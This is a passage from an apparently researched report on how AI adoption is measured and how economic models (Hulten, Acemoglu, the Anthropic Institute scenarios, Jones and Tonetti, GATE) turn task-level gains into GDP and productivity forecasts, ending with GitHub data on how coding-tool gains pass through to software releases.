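Adding the curves gives a score of 0.4 after one year, 3.7 after two and 4.2 after two and a half. An analyst who fitted a single logistic curve at that point would see growth levelling off and estimate a ceiling a little above 4, but a year later the score is 7.2.

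The shape is more convincing than the numbers. Dean Barr, who devised the index, set the three ceilings to add up to 10 and attributes their proportions to research on how earlier general-purpose technologies spread. He calibrated the speeds to "observed enterprise adoption timelines" but doesn't say which ones. He made the third wave slower because tests had found that AI agents were limited in autonomous work. He puts its speed 30% below the second wave's, but his value of 0.32 is only 24% below the second wave's 0.42. Barr compares index scores with later profit margins at ten companies, but that comparison doesn't test when the waves arrive or how fast they rise.

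Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, avoid choosing the number of waves in advance. In their model, each technology grows logistically towards a ceiling that rises as related technologies develop, much as the transistor made room for an industry of other products. This suits AI better than a fixed ceiling. However, the model is theoretical, with ten identical technologies on a random network, and the rate at which one technology raises another's ceiling would be hard to measure.

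People sometimes mistake a pause in adoption for a ceiling. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) revisits a chart that the investment firm Apollo published in September 2025, titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". In official survey data, AI use among American firms with at least 250 employees had fallen from about 14% to 12%. The Census Bureau then broadened its question, and the share measured with the new version rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in early October. The two series can't be joined, but the steady rise in the second makes it very unlikely that large firms had reached their limit in 2025.

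### Adoption lag and intensity of use

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn separated late adoption from light use in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), which covered 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They measured how much of a technology each country used, such as the tonnage of its steamships or the electricity it produced, rather than counting adopters. When use is plotted over time, a late start shifts the curve to the right and light use lowers it throughout. They found that countries had adopted technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies. They also found that differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per head.

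Comin and Martí Mestieri extended the method to 25 technologies in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018). They found that over two centuries the adoption lags of poor countries moved closer to those of rich ones, but the gap in intensity of use widened. In an earlier working-paper version, they estimated that the two trends together explained 80% of the divergence in income between rich and poor countries since 1820.

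Two countries with the same adoption lag can therefore differ widely in how much work AI does. Suppose that AI reaches both in the same year and could do 45% of the tasks in each. If firms in one country use it for 40% of those tasks and firms in the other use it for 10%, AI does 18% of all work in the first and 4.5% in the second.

Nigeria may be a case of wide adoption but light use. Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026) cites World Bank figures showing that the share of formal Nigerian businesses using AI rose from under 5% in 2022 to about 40% in 2025, the same level as in the United States. Yet people in Nigeria used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, very little. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. Nigeria scored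 0.2 and Singapore 4.57, so use per working-age person was about 23 times as high in Singapore. The mix of uses also varied by country. Over half of the use in India was for coding, compared with about a third worldwide. The Claude figures cover only one company's product, and the two Nigerian figures describe different people because most Nigerians work outside formal businesses, but the evidence still casts doubt on the idea that equal adoption means equal use.

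### What each survey counts

The standard American figure for business use of AI comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025 the question was whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". That wording was meant to exclude simple jobs like drafting emails, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Since 17 November 2025 the question has been about use "in any of its business functions".

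Growth figures from the Federal Reserve (2026) imply that just under 10% of firms said yes to the old question before the change. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives the first result on the new question, for 3–16 November, as 17.3%. The share reached about 22% in July 2026 and 24.6% in early October. On the old question, adoption had risen by only 3.9 points in a year.

On 19 October the Bureau changed the question again. To comply with a presidential order, it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and adds that the former name was AI. In the next result, the share of firms reporting AI use fell slightly to 24.2%. The share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, which cautions that nobody has established why. Among firms that answered yes or no, the share using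 AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%.

Griliches could estimate his ceilings because he had data for most of each curve. The Census figures don't yet cover enough of the curve to do this. The rise from 17.3% to 24.6% fits a ceiling of 100% with a speed of 0.5 a year, but it also fits a ceiling of 30% with a speed of 1.4. The two curves stay less than one percentage point apart over those eleven months, but by the end of 2028 the first would be at 50% and the second at 30%.

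Other counts of adoption are much higher, mostly because the questions and the people surveyed differ. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*. Goldman Sachs surveyed graduates of its training programme for small businesses (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, publishes separate figures for individuals and for firms, the latter summarised in the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026). Ramp, which handles card payments and bills for businesses, counts how many of its customers pay for AI products.

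| Source | Who or what it covers | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, 2025 | US firms | Producing goods or services, last two weeks | Just under 10% |
| Census Bureau, October 2026 | US firms | Any business function, last two weeks | 24.6% |
| OECD, via Kommersant | Firms in OECD countries, 2025 | Use of AI by the firm | 20.3% (large firms 52.1%) |
| Ramp | Its American business customers | Payment for an AI product | A little under half around the start of 2026 |
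| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Active use, according to an executive | 69% |
| Goldman Sachs, via The Tribune | 2,473 graduates of its programme, August 2026 | Use of AI by the business | 86% |
| McKinsey, 2026 | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |
| OECD, via Nairametrics | Nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries | Daily use for work | Under 10% |

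The measured share of firms using AI can range from 10% to almost 70%, depending on how the question is worded, how firms are weighted and which firms are included. The broader Census wording accounts for most of the rise from 10% to about 18%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, weights firms by number of employees, which raises the share from 18% to 32% because large firms use AI more and most firms are small. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share is 50–60%, or 60–70% when weighted by employees.

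Survey results also depend on who answers. The Goldman Sachs survey covers only business owners who completed the bank's own course, and they are probably keener on new tools than the average business owner. A firm's answer can also miss AI use by its staff. In the Census working paper, workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms reported using it in a business function. Ramp's data record actual payments instead of survey answers, but they miss free accounts and include subscriptions that nobody uses.

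These choices can decide whether a model passes the test its author set. Chen would treat surveys showing fewer than 20% of enterprises deploying AI through 2028 as evidence against rapid growth in capability and use, and names both the Census Bureau and McKinsey as sources. McKinsey's figure was far above 20% before Chen wrote the paper, while the Census figure for all firms was still between 17% and 20% in the six months to May 2026.

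An average for all firms also obscures a widening gap between large and small firms. According to the OECD, the adoption rate among firms with at least 250 employees was 23 percentage points higher than among firms with fewer than 50 in 2023, and 35 points higher in 2025. The OECD expects that, without more support for smaller firms, over 80% of large firms will use AI by 2030, compared with about 45% of all firms.

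Firms seem to predict their own near-term AI use accurately. Around the end of 2025, 22% told the Census Bureau that they expected to be using AI within six months, and the survey found that about that share were using it in July.

### Depth of use and the capability overhang

Chen's d is a fraction of tasks, so none of these percentages measures it. In the Census working paper, 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI an average of 1.5 hours a week, which is less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Of the Goldman Sachs graduates who used AI, 18% said they had fully integrated it into their core operations. McKinsey's figure for redesigned workflows is not much higher, at about a quarter outside the top performers.

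Multiplying adoption by depth of use gives d. If firms employing 32% of workers use AI, and they hand over a tenth of the tasks it could do for them, d is about 3%. The tenth is made up, but the surveys of depth suggest that the true value of d is much closer to 3% than to 32%.

Researchers first used the phrase "capability overhang" for abilities that a model had but nobody had discovered. OpenAI has since used it for the gap between what AI systems can do and what people get out of them. In Chen's notation, this gap is s(1 − d). In the worked example with a midpoint in year 3, the overhang peaks at about 36% of all tasks in year 2. It later settles at 12% because d never rises above 0.8.

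OpenAI's evidence for the gap compares its own users. In its 2025 report on business customers, workers in the top 5% by use sent six times as many messages as the median worker. In early 2026 it reported that heavy users drew on about seven times as much of its models' "thinking" capability as typical users. These people have access to much the same products, so adoption lag can't explain the difference. Different jobs surely explain part of it, since a programmer has more use for the product than a receptionist. Message counts are also a poor measure of results, and OpenAI sells AI, so it has an interest in describing light use as untapped potential.

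The apparent size of the overhang depends on s, the share of tasks that AI could do, and a test can overstate s. For example, an insurer might try a drafting system on its claims, find too many errors and go back to the old way. If s includes those claims, they add as much to the overhang as they would if the insurer had never heard of the system. The headline adoption figures don't distinguish the two cases.

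## Economic models that multiply task shares into output

Chen's product of s and d gives the share of tasks that AI does. To estimate the change in national output, economists multiply that share by how much cheaper AI makes each task and by the fraction of the economy's total cost that those tasks account for. Published results range from under 1% of extra productivity in ten years to a third more GDP by 2030, although both estimates come from much the same method.

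### Hulten's theorem

The method comes from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose that reviewing contracts accounts for 2% of all costs in an economy, and a new tool lets the same staff review 10% more contracts. The theorem implies that productivity in the whole economy rises by about 0.2%, which is 2% of 10%. For many tasks at once, the formula is

Δ ln TFP ≈ Σ ωᵢ · aᵢ

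Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital. ωᵢ is task i's share of all costs, and aᵢ is the productivity gain in that task. The gains are in logarithms. Small log gains are close to percentages (0.10 is a gain of 10.5%), but a log gain of 0.80 means that productivity more than doubles.

An analyst can use a task's cost share to convert a small improvement in that task into a gain in output, without knowing how a task such as contract review fits together with other work. Firms that minimise costs have already divided their staff and machines so that the last dollar spent on each task brings in the same amount. Moving people between tasks after a small improvement therefore adds almost nothing to the direct saving. This reasoning holds only if the improvement is small and the economy was already using its resources efficiently.

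### Acemoglu's four factors

The economist Daron Acemoglu applied the theorem to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He split the calculation into four factors.

| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | about 20% | Ratings from 2023 of what language models could speed up |
| Share of those worth automating within ten years | 23% | A study of what computer vision costs firms |
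| Labour cost saved in those tasks | 27% | The average of two experiments, with gains of 40% and 14% |
| Labour's share of the costs | about 54% | Industry accounts |

The first two factors mean that AI affects 4.6% of the economy's tasks within ten years, and the last two mean that it cuts the total cost of each affected task by about 14%. Multiplying all four gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowers the total to about 0.53%, because both experiments tested tasks with fairly clear standards of success, and he expects smaller savings where success depends on context. Extra investment would make GDP rise by more than productivity, but *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) still puts his GDP forecast at under 2% over ten years.

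The same theory gives larger totals when the inputs are higher. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula of the same form as Acemoglu's, with much higher inputs in its most extreme scenario. The next table puts those inputs into Acemoglu's calculation one at a time. The paper's equivalent of the second factor is the share of affected work on which people use AI.

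| Input changed | Acemoglu's value | New value | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.66% |
| Exposed share | 20% | 50% | 1.7% |
| Share worth automating | 23% | 60% | 1.7% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 55% | 1.3% |
| Labour's share | 54% | 60% | 0.7% |
| All four | – | – | 9.9% |

Each change alone multiplies the result by less than three, but together they multiply it by fifteen. A forecaster who is moderately optimistic about each factor can therefore end up with a total that looks extreme. According to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, or roughly 7% over a decade. Inputs of 50%, 60%, 40% and 60%, for instance, would produce that total.

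Three of Acemoglu's four inputs are now old, though the fourth, labour's share, has hardly changed. The 23% is the weakest because it comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for a system built for one purpose, whereas the maker of a language model spreads its costs over millions of users. The 27% comes from experiments with early chatbots and writing aids. Those experiments and the exposure ratings predate agents that work for hours.

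Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14% of tasks and that people used it for about 10% of the work in those tasks. Their lowest value for the productivity gain from using AI, 0.30 in logs, implies that AI had already raised overall productivity by about 0.25%, more than a third of Acemoglu's ten-year total. The 0.30 comes from trials, and nobody has found the 0.25% in the national accounts. But even their most modest scenario reaches 0.7% by the start of 2030, less than six years after Acemoglu's paper.

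### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* is a working paper of the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic's Economics team built the model, according to *What will our economic future look like?*, the company's interactive version for the public. Anthropic therefore both backs the project and sells the technology under study. The paper states that the views are the authors' own and that they used Claude as a research and writing assistant.

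In the model, a task is a type of work, such as reviewing a contract, and an instance is one performance of it. Five numbers describe AI:

- *m*, capability: the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, weighted by pay.
- *d*, adoption: the share of instances of those tasks in which people use AI.
- *a*, productivity: the log gain on each of those instances.
- *ψ*, autonomy: the share of those instances that AI performs outright, with the rest going to workers whom it helps.
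- *ρ*, new work: the number of new human tasks for each task that AI takes over.

Capability and adoption follow logistic curves. The ceiling for capability is 62.4%, the share of American workers in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), and the ceiling for adoption is 100%. The productivity gain changes in a straight line, and the other two numbers stay constant. The first three give a version of Hulten's formula:

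Δ ln TFP ≈ s_L · m · d · a

Here s_L is labour's share of income, 0.6. In the substantial scenario for 2030, the right-hand side is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 0.032, while the exact solution is 0.029. Autonomy doesn't appear in the formula because a given cost saving on a contract review adds the same amount to productivity whether a machine does the review or a lawyer does it faster.

GDP in that scenario rises by 8.3%, more than twice as much as productivity. Korinek and colleagues give an approximate equation for output per worker that accounts for the difference:

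Δ ln(Y/L) ≈ mda + (1 − ρ)ψmd − (1 − σ)ψmda − σ(s_K/s_L)Δ ln r

s_K is capital's share of income (0.4) and r is the price of renting capital, such as machines or computing power. σ, set to 0.5, is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people replace one task's output with another's when prices change. The four terms come to 0.054 + 0.0675 − 0.020 − 0.015, or about 0.086.

The first term is the cost saving. The second is larger and comes from moving work to machines, which frees people to produce something else. It shrinks if AI also creates new human tasks. The third term reflects a shift in spending towards the work that only people still do, since that work has become relatively expensive. The last reflects the rise in the price of machines as demand for them grows. Split another way, about 3 points of the extra GDP come from higher productivity and about 5 from a capital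 stock that is 13.8% larger. Hulten's formula alone leaves out more than half of the gain.

Workers' share of the gains also depends on the price of capital. The model assumes that the capital stock grows by 3% for each 1% rise in the rental price, so capital gets more expensive and the average wage rises by only 2.1%. If investors could add capital without limit at today's rental price, the average wage would rise by 5.4%.

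The model calculates unemployment with a separate set of equations. AI affects only cognitive occupations, while higher output raises demand for other workers, such as electricians. Each year, cognitive wages fall half of the remaining way to the level at which employers would keep all their staff, and employers lay off the workers they don't need at the current wage. Those workers have trouble moving to other occupations. In normal times, an hour of job search outside their own occupational group is only 17% as effective as an hour inside it, and the two larger scenarios assume that moving becomes even harder.

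AI also speeds up research, but only because research receives a share of a larger GDP. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is just 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. The assumed values of *a* already include any speed-up from AI improving AI, so this model can't produce a runaway acceleration by itself.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs for 2030** | | | |
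| Capability (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Log gain per instance (a) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Autonomy (ψ) | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task (ρ) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of job search outside one's group | 17% | 8% | 4% |
| Share of their staff shortage that growing occupations advertise each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
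| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Productivity (TFP), compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

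The first three inputs are 2.5, 3 and 2.7 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, and the effect on GDP is twenty times as large. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say the data so far don't rule out any of them. All three scenarios are set to start from the same point in mid-2026, and they diverge almost entirely after 2027.

Adoption must grow at a logistic speed of about 0.5 a year to rise from 10% in mid-2026 to 40% at the start of 2030. That speed also fits the recent Census figures for firms if their ceiling is 100%. The extreme scenario needs a speed of about 0.74, well below Chen's 2.0. But the Census Bureau counts firms rather than instances, and the 10% starting value for instances is a judgement based on how lightly those firms use AI.

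The starting value for capability comes from records of which work tasks people use Claude for, so a task that AI could do but nobody has tried counts as one it can't do. The 2030 values come from ratings of what is feasible. Part of the rise from 14% to 30% or 50% could therefore come from the change in measurement method rather than from a change in what AI can do.

Two scenarios with the same m · d · a can have very different results for workers. Korinek and colleagues rerun the substantial scenario with the extreme values for autonomy, new tasks and job search, and with capital that is harder to add. GDP still rises by 7.2%, but workers' total income, which rises slightly in the original version, falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP. Restoring cognitive workers' income would then take 84% of the gain in GDP.

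In August 2026, the team also asked 10,980 American adults to estimate the model's inputs. Running each complete set of answers through the model gave a median GDP gain of 8.6%, close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half of the results ranged from 3% to 19%. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time, even on a task that suited it.

Anthropic says the model leaves out catastrophic risks, politics, business cycles and financial crises. In the model, layoffs cannot reduce spending and thereby cause more layoffs. It assumes everyone within an occupational group earns the same wage, groups computing power with all other capital, and includes no rapid progress in robots, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. Outside economists, including Acemoglu, commented on a draft. Anthropic lists some criticisms that remain open: exposed occupations might grow instead of shrinking,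 the extreme scenario may be only a thought experiment, the modest one may understate effects already visible, and AI may speed up technological progress by more than the model allows.

### Weak links

When σ is below 1, tasks are complements, which means that having more of one is little help without more of the others. A task that stays slow is then a weak link, like the surveyor's visit in the insurance example. The arithmetic is simplest when σ is 0.5. Suppose that tasks accounting for 20% of all costs become free, and measure everything relative to its level today. Total output Y depends on output in the improved tasks (A) and in the rest (B) as follows:

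1/Y = 0.2/A + 0.8/B

If A becomes infinite, the first term falls to zero. With B unchanged at 1, Y is 1/0.8 = 1.25, so output rises by only 25%. Similarly, cutting two hours from a ten-hour journey raises the average speed by 25%.

Output rises by 25% if the people and machines that used to do the free tasks do nothing else. If they all move to the remaining tasks, B also rises to 1.25 and output rises by 56%. The next table compares these two cases with Hulten's formula for gains of different sizes, with σ fixed at 0.5.

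| Productivity in the improved 20% | Hulten's formula | Exact, if freed resources move | Exact, if the rest stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% higher | +1.9% | +1.9% | +1.9% |
| Doubled | +15% | +13% | +11% |
| 10 times | +58% | +34% | +22% |
| 100 times | +151% | +49% | +25% |
| Free | no limit | +56% | +25% |

For small gains, it makes no difference which column one uses. As the gain grows, Hulten's formula keeps adding to output because it treats the task's share of costs as fixed. In fact, a task that becomes very cheap soon accounts for hardly any of the economy's costs.

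Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti generalise the last row. If tasks with cost share s become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so making all of it free would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5. They take cognitive work to be a third of GDP and estimate that making it free would raise GDP by 18% with their preferred σ of 0.3, again assuming that freed workers stay idle. If those workers moved to other tasks and had enough machines to work with, the gain would be about 78%.

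The choice of σ matters at least as much. In the same cognitive-work example, the gain is 50% at σ = 0.5 and 238% at σ = 0.75. Korinek and colleagues took their value of 0.5 from earlier work that traces back to an estimate across three broad groups of occupations. They note that other estimates fall both below and above 1. If σ is 1 or higher, no task is essential and the argument about weak links fails.

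### Slow explosions and fast ones

In Jones and Tonetti's forecasts, automation leads to further automation. New ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks and raise output, and a fixed share of the larger output pays for more research. They estimate the strength of this loop from American industries since 1950. One version of the forecast assumes that AI continues the pattern of private business as a whole, where machines have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. The other assumes that the entire economy comes to resemble the computer industry, where the difference is 9.5 points.

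With the first set of values, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above their old trend. With the second, growth passes 6% in 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite by about 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks. The paper is a preliminary version from March, and its numbers have probably changed. In July, Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gave 13% growth by 2040 as Jones's fastest case.

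Jones and Tonetti sum up the feedback in a single number, Φ. If it is above 1, growth eventually explodes. Their approximation is

Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.43x) / 3%

where x is the yearly rate at which the share of tasks still done by people shrinks. The 0.5% is how fast people improve at their own tasks, the 3% is current growth in total output, and the 1.43 is 1/(1 − σ), so that stronger weak links reduce the feedback. Private business has x = 1.7%, which gives a Φ of about 1 (their exact figure is 0.95). The computer industry has x = 4%, which gives about 2. The threshold is at roughly 1.75%, so a tiny increase in the historical rate of automation would be enough to change the long-run outcome, although growth that barely clears the threshold would take a very long time to explode.

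That makes the measurement of past automation critical, and it is shaky. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each one was in each period. They call this a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, the advantage of machines over people in private business could be as low as 0.1 points a year instead of 3.6.

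Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) produces much faster growth. Its first module turns investment in chips and research into effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The second turns effective compute into automation. Training larger systems lets AI do more kinds of tasks, and running more copies has the same effect as adding workers. In the third, output pays for the next round of investment. Potlogea and Ho report that growth in the model can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year when AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70% of them.

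Three added assumptions were meant to slow growth in the model: AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how much AI could ever automate, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

| | Jones and Tonetti | GATE |
|---|---|---|
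| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 0.3 | about 0.6 |
| What drives automation | A general stock of ideas that improves all machines | Computing power and algorithms for AI |
| Evidence for its speed | American industries since 1950 | Trends in AI development and expert opinion |
| Investment | A fixed 20% of output | Whatever an ideal planner would choose |
| When a task counts as automated | When machines become the cheaper way to do it | When AI is able to do it |

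The elasticity explains much of the difference. With GATE's value in Jones and Tonetti's formula, making a third of GDP infinitely productive raises output by 87% instead of 18%. But Potlogea and Ho found that growth usually still surged when they made the bottlenecks much tighter, so the other assumptions matter too. The most important is that the number of AI workers can grow. In GATE, companies add AI workers by building more chips, and the planner spends heavily on chips because automating the world's $50 trillion wage bill would be worth so much.

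That assumption has already led to implausible results. GATE's ideal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, and its default forecast of growth in 2027 is 23%, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. They suggest several reasons why actual investment was lower, including fear of regulation and tasks that need robots, but can't say which is the main one. In the model, AI also starts to affect output as soon as it can do a task, with no adoption lag. Most firms make only light use of the AI they already have, so this alone would make the model's dates far too early.

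*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) points out that Jones and Tonetti's model spreads new ideas evenly over all tasks, although companies would have every reason to aim research at the bottlenecks. The model also has no separate stock of digital workers and no way for AI research to speed up AI in particular. Including any of these features would probably make growth faster, but no one will know by how much until someone builds the model. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mostly because of earlier automation.

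The two models agree near full automation, and *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) explains why. When tasks are complements, automating the last ones is worth far more than automating the first, because it removes the final bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if people must still do 5% of the economy's work, perfectly automating the other 95% multiplies output by 20^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is 3.6 at σ = 0.3. Growth then falls back to the pace at which people get better at the remaining work. Over the next ten or twenty years, however, the amount of investment and the lag between AI gaining an ability and people using it matter far more than whether the last 5% is automated.

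### Where multiplication breaks down

Hulten's theorem is for small changes, but the error is modest even for large ones. With the extreme inputs of Korinek and colleagues, the simple product gives a productivity gain of 15.5%, compared with their exact result of 13.4%. Disagreement about the inputs creates much more uncertainty than this error. The simple product becomes useless only when AI makes a large block of work nearly free, as in the bottom rows of the weak-link table.

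It is harder to correct these models for interactions between tasks. If machine-drafted insurance assessments contain subtle errors, every minute saved in drafting may add half a minute of checking. A model with a separate gain for each task includes the time saved in drafting but has no term for the extra checking. The way jobs combine tasks also affects pay. Korinek and colleagues cite work by David Autor and Neil Thompson in which automating the easy parts of an occupation raises the wage for the remaining work, while automating the expert parts lowers it. Their model leaves this effect out, so it treats two occupations with the same exposed share as identical.

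The formula leaves out new goods. A treatment for an untreatable disease has a zero share of costs before anyone sells it, so the formula counts no gain from it. Neither of the models that Charles Jones helped build corrects this. In the Anthropic Institute's version, new human tasks give displaced workers something to do but add no new kind of product. Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed and treat inventions as better ways to do old tasks, because in a model of weak links, adding an essential task could reduce output.

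Even a model that predicts GDP accurately will miss some of AI's effects. A family that used to pay $50 to have a letter translated and now uses a free chatbot is better off, but GDP is $50 lower unless they spend the money on something else. Korinek and colleagues assign no value to household use of AI because most of it lies outside GDP. Harm can also raise GDP. If a government hires a thousand people to defend hospitals against AI-assisted attacks, their salaries add to GDP, although the hospitals are at best as safe as before.

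*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that weak links delay large economic gains, because nearly all of these links have to be removed first, but may bring risks forward, because breaking one link can be enough to stop the whole chain. An attacker who uses AI to disable a payment system doesn't need AI that can also run a bank. The payment system's tiny share of costs would be a very poor guide to the damage.

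## How much of a task-level gain survives

Acemoglu's forecast and the Anthropic Institute's scenarios both start from how much AI speeds up a task, and then convert that gain into national output. But a programmer who writes code twice as fast may not ship twice as much software, and a company that ships more software may not sell more of it. Pass-through is the fraction of a gain at one stage that survives to the next. If the gain is g₁ at one stage and g₂ at the next, then

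pass-through = g₂ / g₁

Suppose AI doubles the amount of code a team writes (a gain of 100%), finished features rise by 40%, and sales rise by 10%. Pass-through, the share of a percentage gain that carries over to the next step, is 40% from code to features and 25% from features to sales. Multiplying the two gives a pass-through of 10% from code to sales.

For large gains, it is often better to calculate pass-through as ln G₂ / ln G₁, where G₁ and G₂ are the multiples by which output grows at the earlier and later stages (2 for a doubling). In the example, the pass-through from code to features is then 49% instead of 40%. The two methods give nearly the same result when gains are small.

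### From lines of code to downloads

Pass-through is easiest to measure in software because developers leave a record of every stage. They change lines of code in files and save related changes together as a commit. In a pull request, they ask colleagues to review a set of changes before it joins the main version. Each project has its own repository, and its packaged versions for users are called releases.

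*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code, using public records and Microsoft's internal data on who used which tool. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because apparent non-users today may be using AI privately.

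The next table gives their estimates for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption. Autocomplete is the 2022 version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as people typed. The agents are tools such as Claude Code that write and edit code alongside a developer. People adopted them in 2025, when the best models behind them ranged from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5. The pass-through columns are new calculations.

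| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents | Agents' pass-through from the stage above | The same, in logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | – | – |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | 25% | 50% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | 58% | 70% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | 60% | 68% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | 39% | 45% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | 80% | 81% |

For the agents, 19% of the gain in commits carries through to releases, or 25% when gains are measured in logs. The biggest loss is at the first step, from lines of code to files. Some of the gain lost there may never have been real, since AI agents tend to write wordier code.

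The paper's headline figures are a 180% rise in commits and a 30% rise in releases. Both are in line with adding up separate estimates for each type of tool. For commits, these are 36% for autocomplete, 109% for agents that work alongside people, and 34% for agents that work alone. Each estimate comes from a different group of adopters, so no single group had a measured gain of 180%. The releases figure leaves out agents that work alone because they can't publish releases. Dividing 30 by 180 gives a pass-through from commits to releases of 17%, but leaving those agents out of the commits figure as well raises it to 21%.

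That ratio is rough. Demirer and colleagues could estimate the effect on releases only for developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption. For Claude Code, that left 2,800 people out of more than 17,000. Commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of agent users but by only 62% among the most active. If the people who publish releases resemble the most active quarter, the ratio for them is about a third rather than a fifth. The effect also varied by tool. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users and hardly at all among users of OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's own agent. The estimates also count every release equally, regardless of how many new features it has.

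To explain the losses, Demirer and colleagues treat each stage as a combination of what the previous stage delivers and human effort. If the input from the previous stage is multiplied by A, output is multiplied by

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the weight of the earlier stage's input, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between that input and human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. Applying the formula five times turns a 228% rise in lines into a 9% rise in releases, close to the observed 10%. With the same values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%. Fitting two constants to five numbers can't establish how software production works, but it does show that speeding up the first stage alone gains little. The newer agents did better on releases because they also help with later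 stages, such as preparing pull requests.

The next stage is getting people to use the software. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month between 2023 and early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed about the same. The share with fewer than ten ratings by then rose from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new apps did not rise in the Android or Chrome stores either. The extra apps may be worse, or people may have no more time for apps than before. If time is the limit, no improvement in coding tools would raise total use by much.

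### A company that set out to double its output

GitHub's public projects differ from ordinary employment, where someone pays for the result. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year. Output was measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers mostly used Cursor at first and then Claude Code, with no spending limit.

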